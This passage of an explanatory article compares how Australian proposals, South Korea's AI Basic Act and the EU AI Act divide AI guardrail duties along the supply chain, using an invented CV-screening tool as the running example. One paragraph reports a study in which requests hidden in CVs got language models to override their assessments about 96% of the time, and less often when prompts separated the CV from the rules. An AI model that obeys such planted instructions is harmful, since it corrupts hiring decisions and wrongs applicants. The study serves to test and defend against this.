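# Mandatory AI guardrails across the supply chain: how duties are divided between developers, deployers and intermediaries

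## The AI supply chain and the duties in question

Mandatory AI guardrails are legal duties to take preventive steps, such as testing or record-keeping, when building, supplying or using artificial intelligence. Most AI products pass through several organisations before they affect anyone. These organisations and the links between them make up the AI supply chain, and a legislature imposing these duties has to decide who in the chain will bear them. Upstream means nearer to the making of an AI model, and downstream means nearer to its use.

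An AI model is the trained mathematical core of a product, and an AI system is the whole product, including the surrounding software. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation on mandatory guardrails, the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the ChatGPT app as an example of a system and GPT-4 as the model inside it. Few firms now build every part themselves. One product described in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) combines the work of at least four participants, not counting any suppliers of extra data or computing power. The paper argues that dividing the work this way makes it harder to enforce quality controls or assign liability.

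### From the model to the rejected applicant

An invented example shows why. A company trains a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of writing to produce text. A software firm trains the model further on past hiring decisions (fine-tuning) and uses it to build a tool that scores CVs against a job description. The firm sells the tool through a cloud marketplace, an online shop where businesses rent software. An employer with 400 applications for one post sets the tool to pass on the 30 highest-scoring. A well-qualified applicant scores too low and is rejected.

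The company that trained the model is a developer, meaning an organisation that builds, trains or adapts an AI model or system. EU law uses a similar but separately defined term, "provider". The company knows what data went into the model and how the model performed in tests. It can retrain the model, teach it to refuse certain requests and set terms for customers. It does not know what the job was, what the CVs contained or what the employer did with the scores, and it may never have heard of the tool.

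A software firm that replaces one underlying model with another may change which applicants are rejected, even if the employer changes no settings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured typically White names by 2.12 percentage points. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and most leaned the other way, by up to 3.01 points. These average gaps are small, but among the newer models, changing only the name changed the answer in about 2% of pairs for the most consistent model and 15% for the least consistent. The study used a short yes-or-no instruction and did not test a commercial hiring product, so the gaps in a finished tool could differ.

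The software firm is a developer too, because it adapts the model. A firm that fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model is usually called a downstream modifier. The software firm knows and can change its fine-tuning data, its instructions to the model and its scoring rule. It cannot inspect the data used to train the original model, and unless its contracts say otherwise, it does not see the employer's real applicants or learn how they fared.

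Some faults arise when a firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs and 14 job descriptions. When a model compared two CVs, their order significantly affected its choice. The toolmaker can detect this by running each pair in both orders. The researchers also hid requests in CVs for the model to override its assessment. These succeeded about 96% of the time, but under 6% once the prompt clearly separated the CV's text from the rules for judging it. The toolmaker can make that change to the prompt without help from the company that trained the model.

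The marketplace is an intermediary, an organisation between the developer and the deployer. Cloud services, websites that host models, importers, distributors and resellers are also intermediaries. The marketplace knows who sells the tool and who rents it. It can demand documents from the seller, refuse to list the tool or withdraw it from sale. It cannot easily tell whether the scores are fair, because it does not know how the firm built the tool or what the employer wanted in a candidate.

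The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or to serve others. It knows the job and the applicants, chose the cut-off of 30, and decides whether a person reads the CVs below it. It cannot see why the tool gave a particular score. It also never meets the people it turns away, so it cannot tell a wrongful rejection from a correct one, and no supplier can fix this.

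The applicant knows only what was in the CV and that it was rejected, and may not know that software was involved. Even if the employer disclosed this, nobody could immediately tell whether the fault lay in the original model, the order of comparison or the cut-off, because each organisation holds a different part of the evidence.

These roles describe activities, and one firm can have several. An employer that builds its own CV tool is both developer and deployer. OpenAI runs a research laboratory, supplies models to other firms and operates a chatbot. The roles are hardest to separate when a deployer changes what it bought. If an employer retrains a CV tool it bought on its own personnel records, lawmakers have to decide how large a change makes the employer answerable as a developer. The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public for views on this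 question.

### API access and downloadable weights

How much the model's developer can see and do after release depends on how the software firm accesses the model. The firm may use an application programming interface (API), which sends each CV over the internet to the developer's computers and returns an answer. In that case the developer still runs the model, so it can filter requests, keep records where its privacy terms allow, change the model for every customer at once, or cut a customer off.

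OpenAI attaches conditions to this kind of access. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes steps in employment without human review, and customers who break the rules may lose access. Platforms need OpenAI's approval to let third parties use its models directly, but applications that merely contain a model do not. OpenAI cannot easily check compliance with the rule on human review, because a log of CVs and scores would not show whether a recruiter had read the rejected CVs.

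The firm may instead download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. The developer can forbid some of this in a licence, but it cannot monitor or recall the copy. This difference mattered to the Australian department because it wanted to assign each duty to whoever had the information and the power to intervene.

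Cloud services offer a third arrangement. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS alone operates, so the developer has no access to the logs, the customers' prompts or the answers. To use three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, customers must normally let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*, and Anthropic does not receive the material. Most models on the service carry no such condition. In this arrangement, the only supplier able to read the prompts and answers is an intermediary that did not train the model or choose its use.

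### Who depends on whom

Real chains branch and loop far more than the example does. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents, including news articles, press releases and company blogs, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships described in these documents, then removed rarely mentioned names, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

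Some organisations depend on a developer's models through an intermediary. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. Google has the most supply links (426, counting both purchases and sales), and 1,019 organisations are within two steps downstream of it, compared with 852 for OpenAI. Chip and computing companies such as TSMC and Groq are furthest upstream, while US federal agencies, the US military, Uber and Salesforce are near the buying end.

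The links are also heavily concentrated. The researchers measured this among companies with established ties to one another.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of links held by the best-connected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% |
| Data | 559 | 71% |

The figure for models is equivalent to about 28 equally connected companies holding all the links. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures are clearer on the level than on the trend. The share of the top tenth has grown since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equally connected companies, which points towards a wider spread.

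The researchers began their search from 36 large model providers, so those firms and their partners dominate the map. They counted documented links, which are a poor measure of sales or user numbers, and the map leaves out private contracts. They suspect that figures weighted by revenue would show even more concentration. The extraction seems sound, since of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 were right in every respect, four were uncheckable and one had the wrong status. The map is good evidence that a regulator could easily find the main model suppliers and that a fault in one of their models could spread far along the supply chain. It is much weaker evidence about the many downstream organisations where most decisions about people take place, because an employer that rents a CV tool, for example, rarely makes the news.

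### Preventing harm and answering for it

The law can deal with the rejected applicant's case through liability or a preventive duty. Liability means that someone must answer for harm after it has happened, usually by paying compensation. A preventive duty applies earlier and does not depend on harm. If the law requires testing, an employer that skips it breaks the law even if every rejection was deserved, whereas under liability alone it would owe nothing. The two overlap in practice because fear of a lawsuit can make a firm careful. The Australian department meant its guardrails to work alongside laws that hold organisations accountable after harm has occurred.

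A lawsuit that began in 2023 against Workday, a California company whose screening software many large employers use, shows how an AI supplier can face liability claims. In May 2025 a federal court let Derek Mobley pursue age discrimination claims on behalf of job seekers across the United States, finding that he had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a low bar. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination laws do not protect applicants who live elsewhere and seek jobs outside the state, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

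Preventive duties differ from law to law, but most come from a common stock.

| Duty | What it requires | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify likely harms, reduce them and watch for new ones | The software firm works out how its tool might reject qualified people |
| Testing | Measure performance before release and during use | The firm runs pairs of CVs that differ only in the name |
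| Documentation | Keep records and pass on what others in the chain need | The model's developer tells the software firm about known weaknesses |
| Human oversight | Give a person the means to step in | A recruiter reads CVs below the line and can overrule the score |
| Notice | Tell people that AI plays a part in a decision about them | The employer says so in the job advertisement |
| Complaints | Give people a way to challenge the result | The applicant asks for a fresh review |
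| Incident reports | Tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong | The employer reports a pattern of wrongful rejections |

The Australian department's ten proposed guardrails include most of these. They also include rules on the quality and origin of data, a published account of who is responsible for compliance, and a conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the legal requirements).

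Lawmakers often reserve the heavier duties for high-risk systems, those whose use can seriously affect health, safety or rights. The department put automated CV scanning in this class because it can keep a person out of work and discriminate against whole groups. It thought software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably fall outside the class. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they can serve many purposes and go into many products, and nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed applying guardrails to all such models.

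There are four main positions on who should carry the duties. Some would require every organisation in the supply chain to deal with the risks at the stage it controls, as the department proposed for developers and deployers. Others would place the duties mainly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose mistakes can spread to everyone downstream. A third group would place the main burden on deployers, arguing that harm depends on use and that the same model may be harmless in one workplace and damaging in another. Opponents of new duties argue that existing law on discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and negligence already covers the harms that AI causes.

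## The case for duties on every link in the chain

No single organisation in the CV example could have prevented every fault, because the company that trained the model did not control the cut-off and the employer could not retrain the model. If the law binds only one of them, nobody has to deal with the causes of harm that the other controls. Supporters of duties on every link would therefore make each organisation manage the risks of its own stage and tell the organisations next to it in the chain what they need to know to manage theirs.

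Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the fullest official statement of this view in a consultation paper in September 2024. The government backed away from the plan in December 2025, and its November 2026 announcement concerned the most capable models, so the paper's ten guardrails remain a proposal. They are still useful because the department worked out what each would require of developers and deployers.

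### Duties follow control

Under the department's rule, duties should go to whoever is best equipped to address the risks at each stage. That depends on whether an organisation has the critical information, such as what went into the training data, and whether it can effectively intervene and change the system. A deployer often fails both tests for the model itself, so the department wanted developers to deal with the risks of training and testing. For general-purpose models, the developer would be responsible for the risks of every foreseeable use by its clients, while each client would assess only its own use.

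The department complained that many Australian laws place obligations on businesses that use AI, while few rules deal specifically with how developers build it. It also complained that the laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. It thought lawsuits were too slow and costly a way to change industry practice, especially when a faulty system can spread quickly across the economy, and said people often struggle to prove their case because they cannot find out how a system worked. Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), a group of 13 academics who responded to the consultation, agreed that most Australian laws offer a remedy after a breach without explicitly requiring organisations to reduce harm in advance. Australia does have precedents for acting earlier, such as its therapeutic goods law, which imposes safety obligations before a product reaches the market.

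The complaint is weaker in finance. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, pointed out in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that licensed financial firms must already manage risks, handle complaints and do everything necessary to provide their services efficiently, honestly and fairly, which includes acting before harm occurs. ASIC supported the guardrails but asked the government to reconcile them with these laws, because the new standard would be lower in places. For example, the department proposed that firms use their "best efforts" to label AI-generated content, whereas financial law flatly prohibits false or misleading representations.

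### The ten guardrails, developer by deployer

An attachment to the consultation paper divided each guardrail between the two roles, as summarised here.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for what and how the firm will comply | Publish who oversees and monitors the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce the risks of intended uses, and for general-purpose models those inherent in the model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for new ones |
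| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
| 4. Testing | Test against measures that suit the purpose, and keep improving the system after release | Monitor the system in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Notice | Build in a way to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI helps decide about them or when they are dealing with it directly |
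| 7. Complaints | No duty listed | Set up an internal way for people to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document design, data, training and tests | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Complete one before deployment | A new one may be necessary after retraining or another change that affects compliance |

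Developers of general-purpose models would also have to test their own models for dangerous abilities by attacking them. Any organisation training a large, advanced model that might develop such abilities would have to tell the government about the training run.

Most rows describe one job split between two firms. A recruiter can overrule a CV score only if the software firm has built in a way to do so and the employer has taught the recruiter what the score means. If either firm neglects its part, the other's work is largely wasted.

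The complaints duty falls on deployers alone. In hiring, the employer is the organisation the applicant knows about, and it can reopen the application, but it may not be able to correct a fault in the model. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* that both developers and deployers should offer people a genuine chance of review and remedy. It also wanted both to be able to explain decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

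Conformity assessment falls mainly on developers, who hold the design documents and test results that an assessor would need. The developer, an outside body or a regulator might do the assessment. One assessment of a CV tool could serve every employer that rents it. An employer that retrains the tool might need a new assessment, because the old one would describe a different product. There is a separate dispute about whether lawmakers should require such assessments at all.

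Guardrail 8 is the only one that obliges each side to inform the other. The developer would tell deployers about its data sources, the design decisions that affect performance and the system's known weaknesses, with some protection for trade secrets. Deployers would report significant failures to the developer so that it could improve the model. These reports depend on the complaints duty, because a complaint may be the employer's first sign that the tool is turning away good candidates. The software firm will not learn of the problem unless the employer passes it on.

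The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, objected to the downstream half of this exchange. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), AIIA argued that knowing a model's training data does not show whether the model will work for a particular deployer, and that disclosure would expose valuable commercial secrets. It preferred tests of the model's outputs. This is a good argument about performance, because an employer would learn more from trying the CV tool on past applicants than from reading a description of its training data.

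However, output tests cannot show whether a developer obtained its data lawfully. The Human Technology Institute noted that in 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting sensitive biometric information from the web without consent to train its face recognition tool. The commissioner then found that the Australian Federal Police had also broken privacy law by using the tool. The police would have faced the same problem even if the tool had been perfectly accurate. The institute therefore wanted deployers to make reasonable efforts to confirm that the developer had followed Australian law on data, and developers to give them enough information to do so.

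### When a deployer becomes a developer

To use the table, an organisation must know which column it belongs in. The department defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. On a literal reading, an employer that slightly adapts a rented CV tool takes on the developer's duties. The department recognised this problem but left the boundary open. It noted the EU's approach, under which an organisation takes on those duties if it substantially modifies a system or supplies it under its own name, but did not commit to it.

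Trade and regulatory bodies both thought the definitions needed work. AIIA warned that a deployer whose results feed back into a model's training might count as a developer without deciding to build anything, and that the definition of a deployer was broad enough to include ordinary end users. ASIC added that a firm can change roles during a system's life, or leave the chain through a merger or insolvency. The two roles also barely cover intermediaries. The department suggested only that infrastructure providers might have to share data, disclose the limits of what is on their platforms or take on some of the controls.

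For testing, at least, the Human Technology Institute proposed a more workable boundary. Developers would test a system for the general settings they designed it for and publish the results with terms of use. A deployer that stayed within those terms could rely on the results, but one that significantly altered the model or put it to a different use would have to run its own tests. An employer that used the CV tool to choose staff for redundancy would have to test it again, even if it had not changed the code. This rule is better than one based on modification alone, because a new use can create new risks in unchanged software.

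The department also left open how to treat open-source models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it still knows the most about the training data but can no longer control the copies. A deployer can change its copy without knowing what data the model was trained on. The department's two tests would therefore assign duties to different organisations. They can still justify requiring the developer to test thoroughly before release, but a duty to monitor every copy afterwards would be unworkable. The department asked what obligations developers and deployers should each have, and how to define "open source" so that firms could not use the label to escape regulation.

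Respondents disagreed most sharply about the department's proposal to cover every general-purpose model. The department asked whether some models should have fewer or different duties, and whether a technical measure, such as the number of calculations used in training, could identify the high-risk ones. ASIC supported covering them all, partly because they could cause harm quickly and widely, but AIIA said that many uses, such as customer service chatbots, may carry little risk. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view.

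AIIA's point exposes a flaw in the definition, which depends on how many purposes a model can serve, not how powerful it is, and so can cover a small, weak model that is versatile. *Mandatory Guardrails*, written by AI safety campaigners who wanted meaningful duties on the leading laboratories, made the related argument that a single set of rules for every model, developer and deployer would probably regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both.

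### Agreement on control, disagreement on legislation

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, opposed much of the plan but accepted the idea behind it. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it wrote that parties should be accountable where their decisions can effectively manage a risk, which is close to the department's own rule. It observed that users have little control over the quality of the technology but strongly influence where it is used and with what safeguards.

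The two bodies disagreed about what should follow. The Productivity Commission wanted the government to look first at existing law, then at amending it, and to write new rules only if they would bring a net benefit. For general-purpose models, it preferred to wait for real risks to emerge. In its submission, the Commission therefore challenged the need for new duties much more than the way the department divided them.

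Supporters of the guardrails disagreed about what kind of legislation to use. The department had offered three options: adding the guardrails to existing laws one sector at a time, passing a framework law with common definitions that existing regulators would enforce, or passing a single AI Act. Angus and colleagues favoured an AI Act and a central body to keep the rules up to date. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, said in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) that guardrails across the supply chain could reduce harm but that a comprehensive Act was premature. ASIC preferred either of the first two options because existing regulators know their industries, though it conceded that an AI Act would probably do more to close gaps between them.

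### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has put a version of shared duties into law. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration. The Act regulates two kinds of AI business. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, developers develop and provide AI, while deployers provide products or services using AI obtained from a developer.

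South Korea has gone further than Australia in settling who counts as a developer. Modifying a system counts as developing it if the change significantly affects performance, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company that commissions a system may also be its developer if it has enough control over the design. One company can be both a developer and a deployer, but a business that uses AI only for internal experiments, testing or reference is not a deployer.

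The South Korean definition of a deployer is narrower than the Australian one because a deployer must provide something to users, whereas the Australian definition expressly included deployment for an organisation's internal purposes. According to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the South Korean Act defines a user as a person who receives AI products or services, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects. An employer that rents a CV tool receives a product and supplies it to nobody, so it appears to be a user, which would put it outside both regulated roles. The rejected applicant would be an affected person. If this reading is right, the South Korean law covers the firms that supply the tool but not the employer that sets the cut-off.

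The heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, a category similar to high-risk systems that includes AI used to assess school pupils. Businesses supplying it must arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. They need only "make efforts" to assess its effects on basic rights in advance, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so suppliers have a commercial reason to do the assessment. Separate duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

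The Act mostly imposes these duties on AI businesses in general, without dividing them in detail as Australia does. The decree and government guidelines divide them more fully, but the lawyer Andrew Eichen notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the guidelines are not legally binding and will probably change. The Taiwanese news outlet DIGITIMES used medical scanning to illustrate the confusion that can result. One company writes the software that reads a scan, another builds it into a machine, a hospital and its doctors use the machine, and a patient is affected by the diagnosis. The outlet found it unclear which of them was the "user" and expected disputes over contracts.

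South Korea's experience cannot yet show whether shared duties prevent harm. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the obligations but temporarily suspended fines. Even when fines apply, the maximum is 30 million won (about $22,500). IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises that sum as nominal, and it would hardly affect a large developer's decision whether to comply.

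### Owned by none and paid for twice

The main objection to sharing duties is that each organisation can leave the work to another. ASIC supported shared duties but warned of gaps in oversight and of firms shifting accountability to one another. It also noted that many guardrails depend on another organisation's compliance. If the software firm conceals a known weakness, the employer cannot manage it or train recruiters to spot it. Punishing the employer would then seem unfair, but excusing it would give every deployer a reason to blame its supplier. The boundary is still disputed in the EU, where the Business Software Alliance asked the European Commission in June 2026 to clarify which transparency duties belong to providers and which to deployers.

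The other half of the objection is about cost. Ai Group, which represents employers, feared that small firms would have to hire compliance staff or consultants with money they would otherwise spend on research or expansion. It also complained in *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) that continuing duties to monitor a system would tie a seller and a buyer together for longer than an ordinary sale would. The Productivity Commission noted that most businesses using AI are already subject to several sets of rules. These concerns are plausible, but neither body estimated the cost of the guardrails.

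AIIA thought contracts and purchasing rules would divide responsibility better in the short term. A contract can fit a particular product more easily than a statute can. But a job applicant is not a party to the contract between the employer and the software firm, and neither has to bargain for the applicant's protection. A small employer may also have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers.

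Giving duties to both developers and deployers mostly does not mean paying for the same work twice, because their tasks differ. For example, the software firm designs a screen that recruiters can understand, and the employer trains its recruiters. Duplication is a real risk in testing, but the Human Technology Institute's reliance rule would remove much of it. Suppose 500 employers rent the same CV tool and use it as intended. The software firm would test once whether changing a name changes a score, and the employers would not have to repeat the test. Each employer would still have to monitor its own use, including the effect of its cut-off score.

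To stop firms passing the blame, ASIC suggested a general duty on everyone in the supply chain to keep the AI system safe, on top of their specific duties. Financial law already works similarly, in that a licensed firm can outsource its administrative work but stays responsible for meeting its licence obligations. The Human Technology Institute proposed that the law presume whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI to be liable for its effects, unless that party can show otherwise. A rejected job applicant could then start by making a claim against the employer, without first working out which company caused the fault.

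These remedies conflict, because a firm that is answerable for the safety of the whole system has reason to recheck its supplier's work, which brings back the double cost. The institute's proposal that firms need only take "reasonable steps" to comply could reconcile them, if regulators accept that relying on a supplier's tests is reasonable when nothing suggests the tests are wrong. The department's division of duties includes none of these remedies, and without them the objection is strong. They would also do little for an employer that builds its own CV tool, which would have both sets of duties and no supplier's tests to rely on.

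## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the most detailed division of duties that any legislature has enacted. It answers several questions that Australia left open, including when a deployer takes on a developer's duties. Its nearest term for a developer is "provider". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Putting a system into service for one's own use also counts, so an employer that builds its own CV tool is a provider.

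The EU AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. Deployers of those systems have fewer duties, and providers of general-purpose models have a separate set. Importers and distributors mostly have to check that the provider has met its own.

### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show firms how to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were behind schedule. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out.

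| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released after this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
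| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, the company that trained the language model in the CV example therefore already has duties under the Act, while the software firm and the employer have another year before theirs begin. The delay covers all of Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27, so the rules on when a deployer becomes a provider do not apply yet either.

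High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption also covers new copies of an existing system. A software firm that launched its CV tool in November 2027 could go on selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it left the design alone. Leaving the design alone would be difficult for a tool built on a language model, because developers keep replacing their models. Gao and colleagues found that swapping the model can change which candidates succeed, but the Act does not specify whether a swap counts as a significant design change.

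### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, or because its use is listed in an annex to the Act. The listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as a tool that scores candidates does. In May 2026 the Commission released draft guidelines with examples to help firms classify their systems, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

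Article 16 lists the provider's duties. The first is to ensure that the system meets the seven technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Requirement | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce foreseeable risks, including those of misuse, throughout the system's life | Consider that recruiters may treat a low score as final |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions used in fine-tuning favoured one group |
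| 11 | Write technical documentation before release | Describe the scoring rule, the underlying model and the tests |
| 12 | Make the system record events automatically | Log each score and the version that produced it |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions, including the system's limits | State the kinds of job for which the firm tested the tool |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let a recruiter overrule a score |
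| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Stop requests hidden in CVs from changing the score |

*Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the provider to run a quality management system, keep its documents and any logs it controls, complete a conformity assessment before release, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, register the system and correct faults. Providers of hiring systems do the conformity assessment themselves, so no independent body would have to examine the CV tool before employers began to use it. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

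After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory rejections could qualify.

### What the deployer must do

The deployer's central duty is to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, from the Commission's help site for the Act, lists the others. The deployer must:

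- assign competent, trained people to oversee the system, with the authority to act;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
- report serious incidents, first to the provider;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
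- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, so the provider partly decides what the law requires of the deployer. If the software firm instructs recruiters to read a sample of the low-scoring CVs, an employer that skips the sample breaks the law. A firm could also write instructions so cautious that no busy employer would follow them, and then blame the employer for any harm.

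Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes, but also on private firms that provide public services or use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who might be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. It must then send the results to the national regulator. A city council that screened job applicants with AI would have to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool normally would not.

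The Omnibus made the assessment easier by letting deployers refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessments they must already carry out. It also allowed deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Act had previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. An employer could therefore check whether its cut-off score excluded more applicants from one ethnic group than another, although the new article does not require this.

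### What providers of general-purpose models must do

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that contain them. Article 53 gives providers of these models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models). They must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

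Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through the supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) reports legal scholar Philipp Hacker's criticism that the Act leaves unclear how open a model must be to qualify.

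The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act leaves it to the firm that builds a hiring system, rather than the model's provider, to test how the model ranks job applicants.

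### How another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25, any one of three events can make a distributor, importer, deployer or other party the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current wording.

The simplest way to become a provider is to rebrand a system, as when a recruitment consultancy puts its own name on the CV tool. The consultancy and the software firm may still agree to divide the obligations differently.

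A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose an employer retrains the CV tool on its own personnel records. If the software firm had foreseen and assessed this kind of retraining, the employer would remain a deployer. If it had not, and the retraining made the scores less accurate or introduced bias, the employer would probably become the provider.

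The remaining event is a change of purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. This can happen without any change to the software.

These rules appear to leave a gap if an employer uses the unaltered CV tool to choose staff for redundancy. The rule on ordinary systems does not apply because the tool is already high-risk, and the rule on substantial modification does not apply because the tool has not been changed. On a literal reading, the employer breaks its duty to follow the instructions but does not become the provider, and nobody has to assess the tool for its new use. The Human Technology Institute's proposal for Australia would cover this case by requiring new tests for a new use.

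### What the first provider still owes

Once another firm becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with its successor. The original Act described this help only in general terms, as necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. Where relevant, it now includes:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance;
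- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- targeted access for testing and validation.

The first provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Even without such a statement, it can protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

The provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies parts of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule matters to the software firm in the CV example because it built its tool on another company's model. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of things the rule covers, which removed any doubt that model developers are included.

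The European Union also set fines for breaching either rule of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Enforcement against some suppliers may still be difficult because the fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a firm that supplies only data or ordinary software tools.

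Suppliers that publish their tools, services or components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The developer of a small open-source general-purpose model is therefore exempt from the Article 53 duty to write documentation for downstream firms, but under Article 25 it must still make an agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk system on the model. The developer may not know who those firms are, because anyone can download the weights.

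### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

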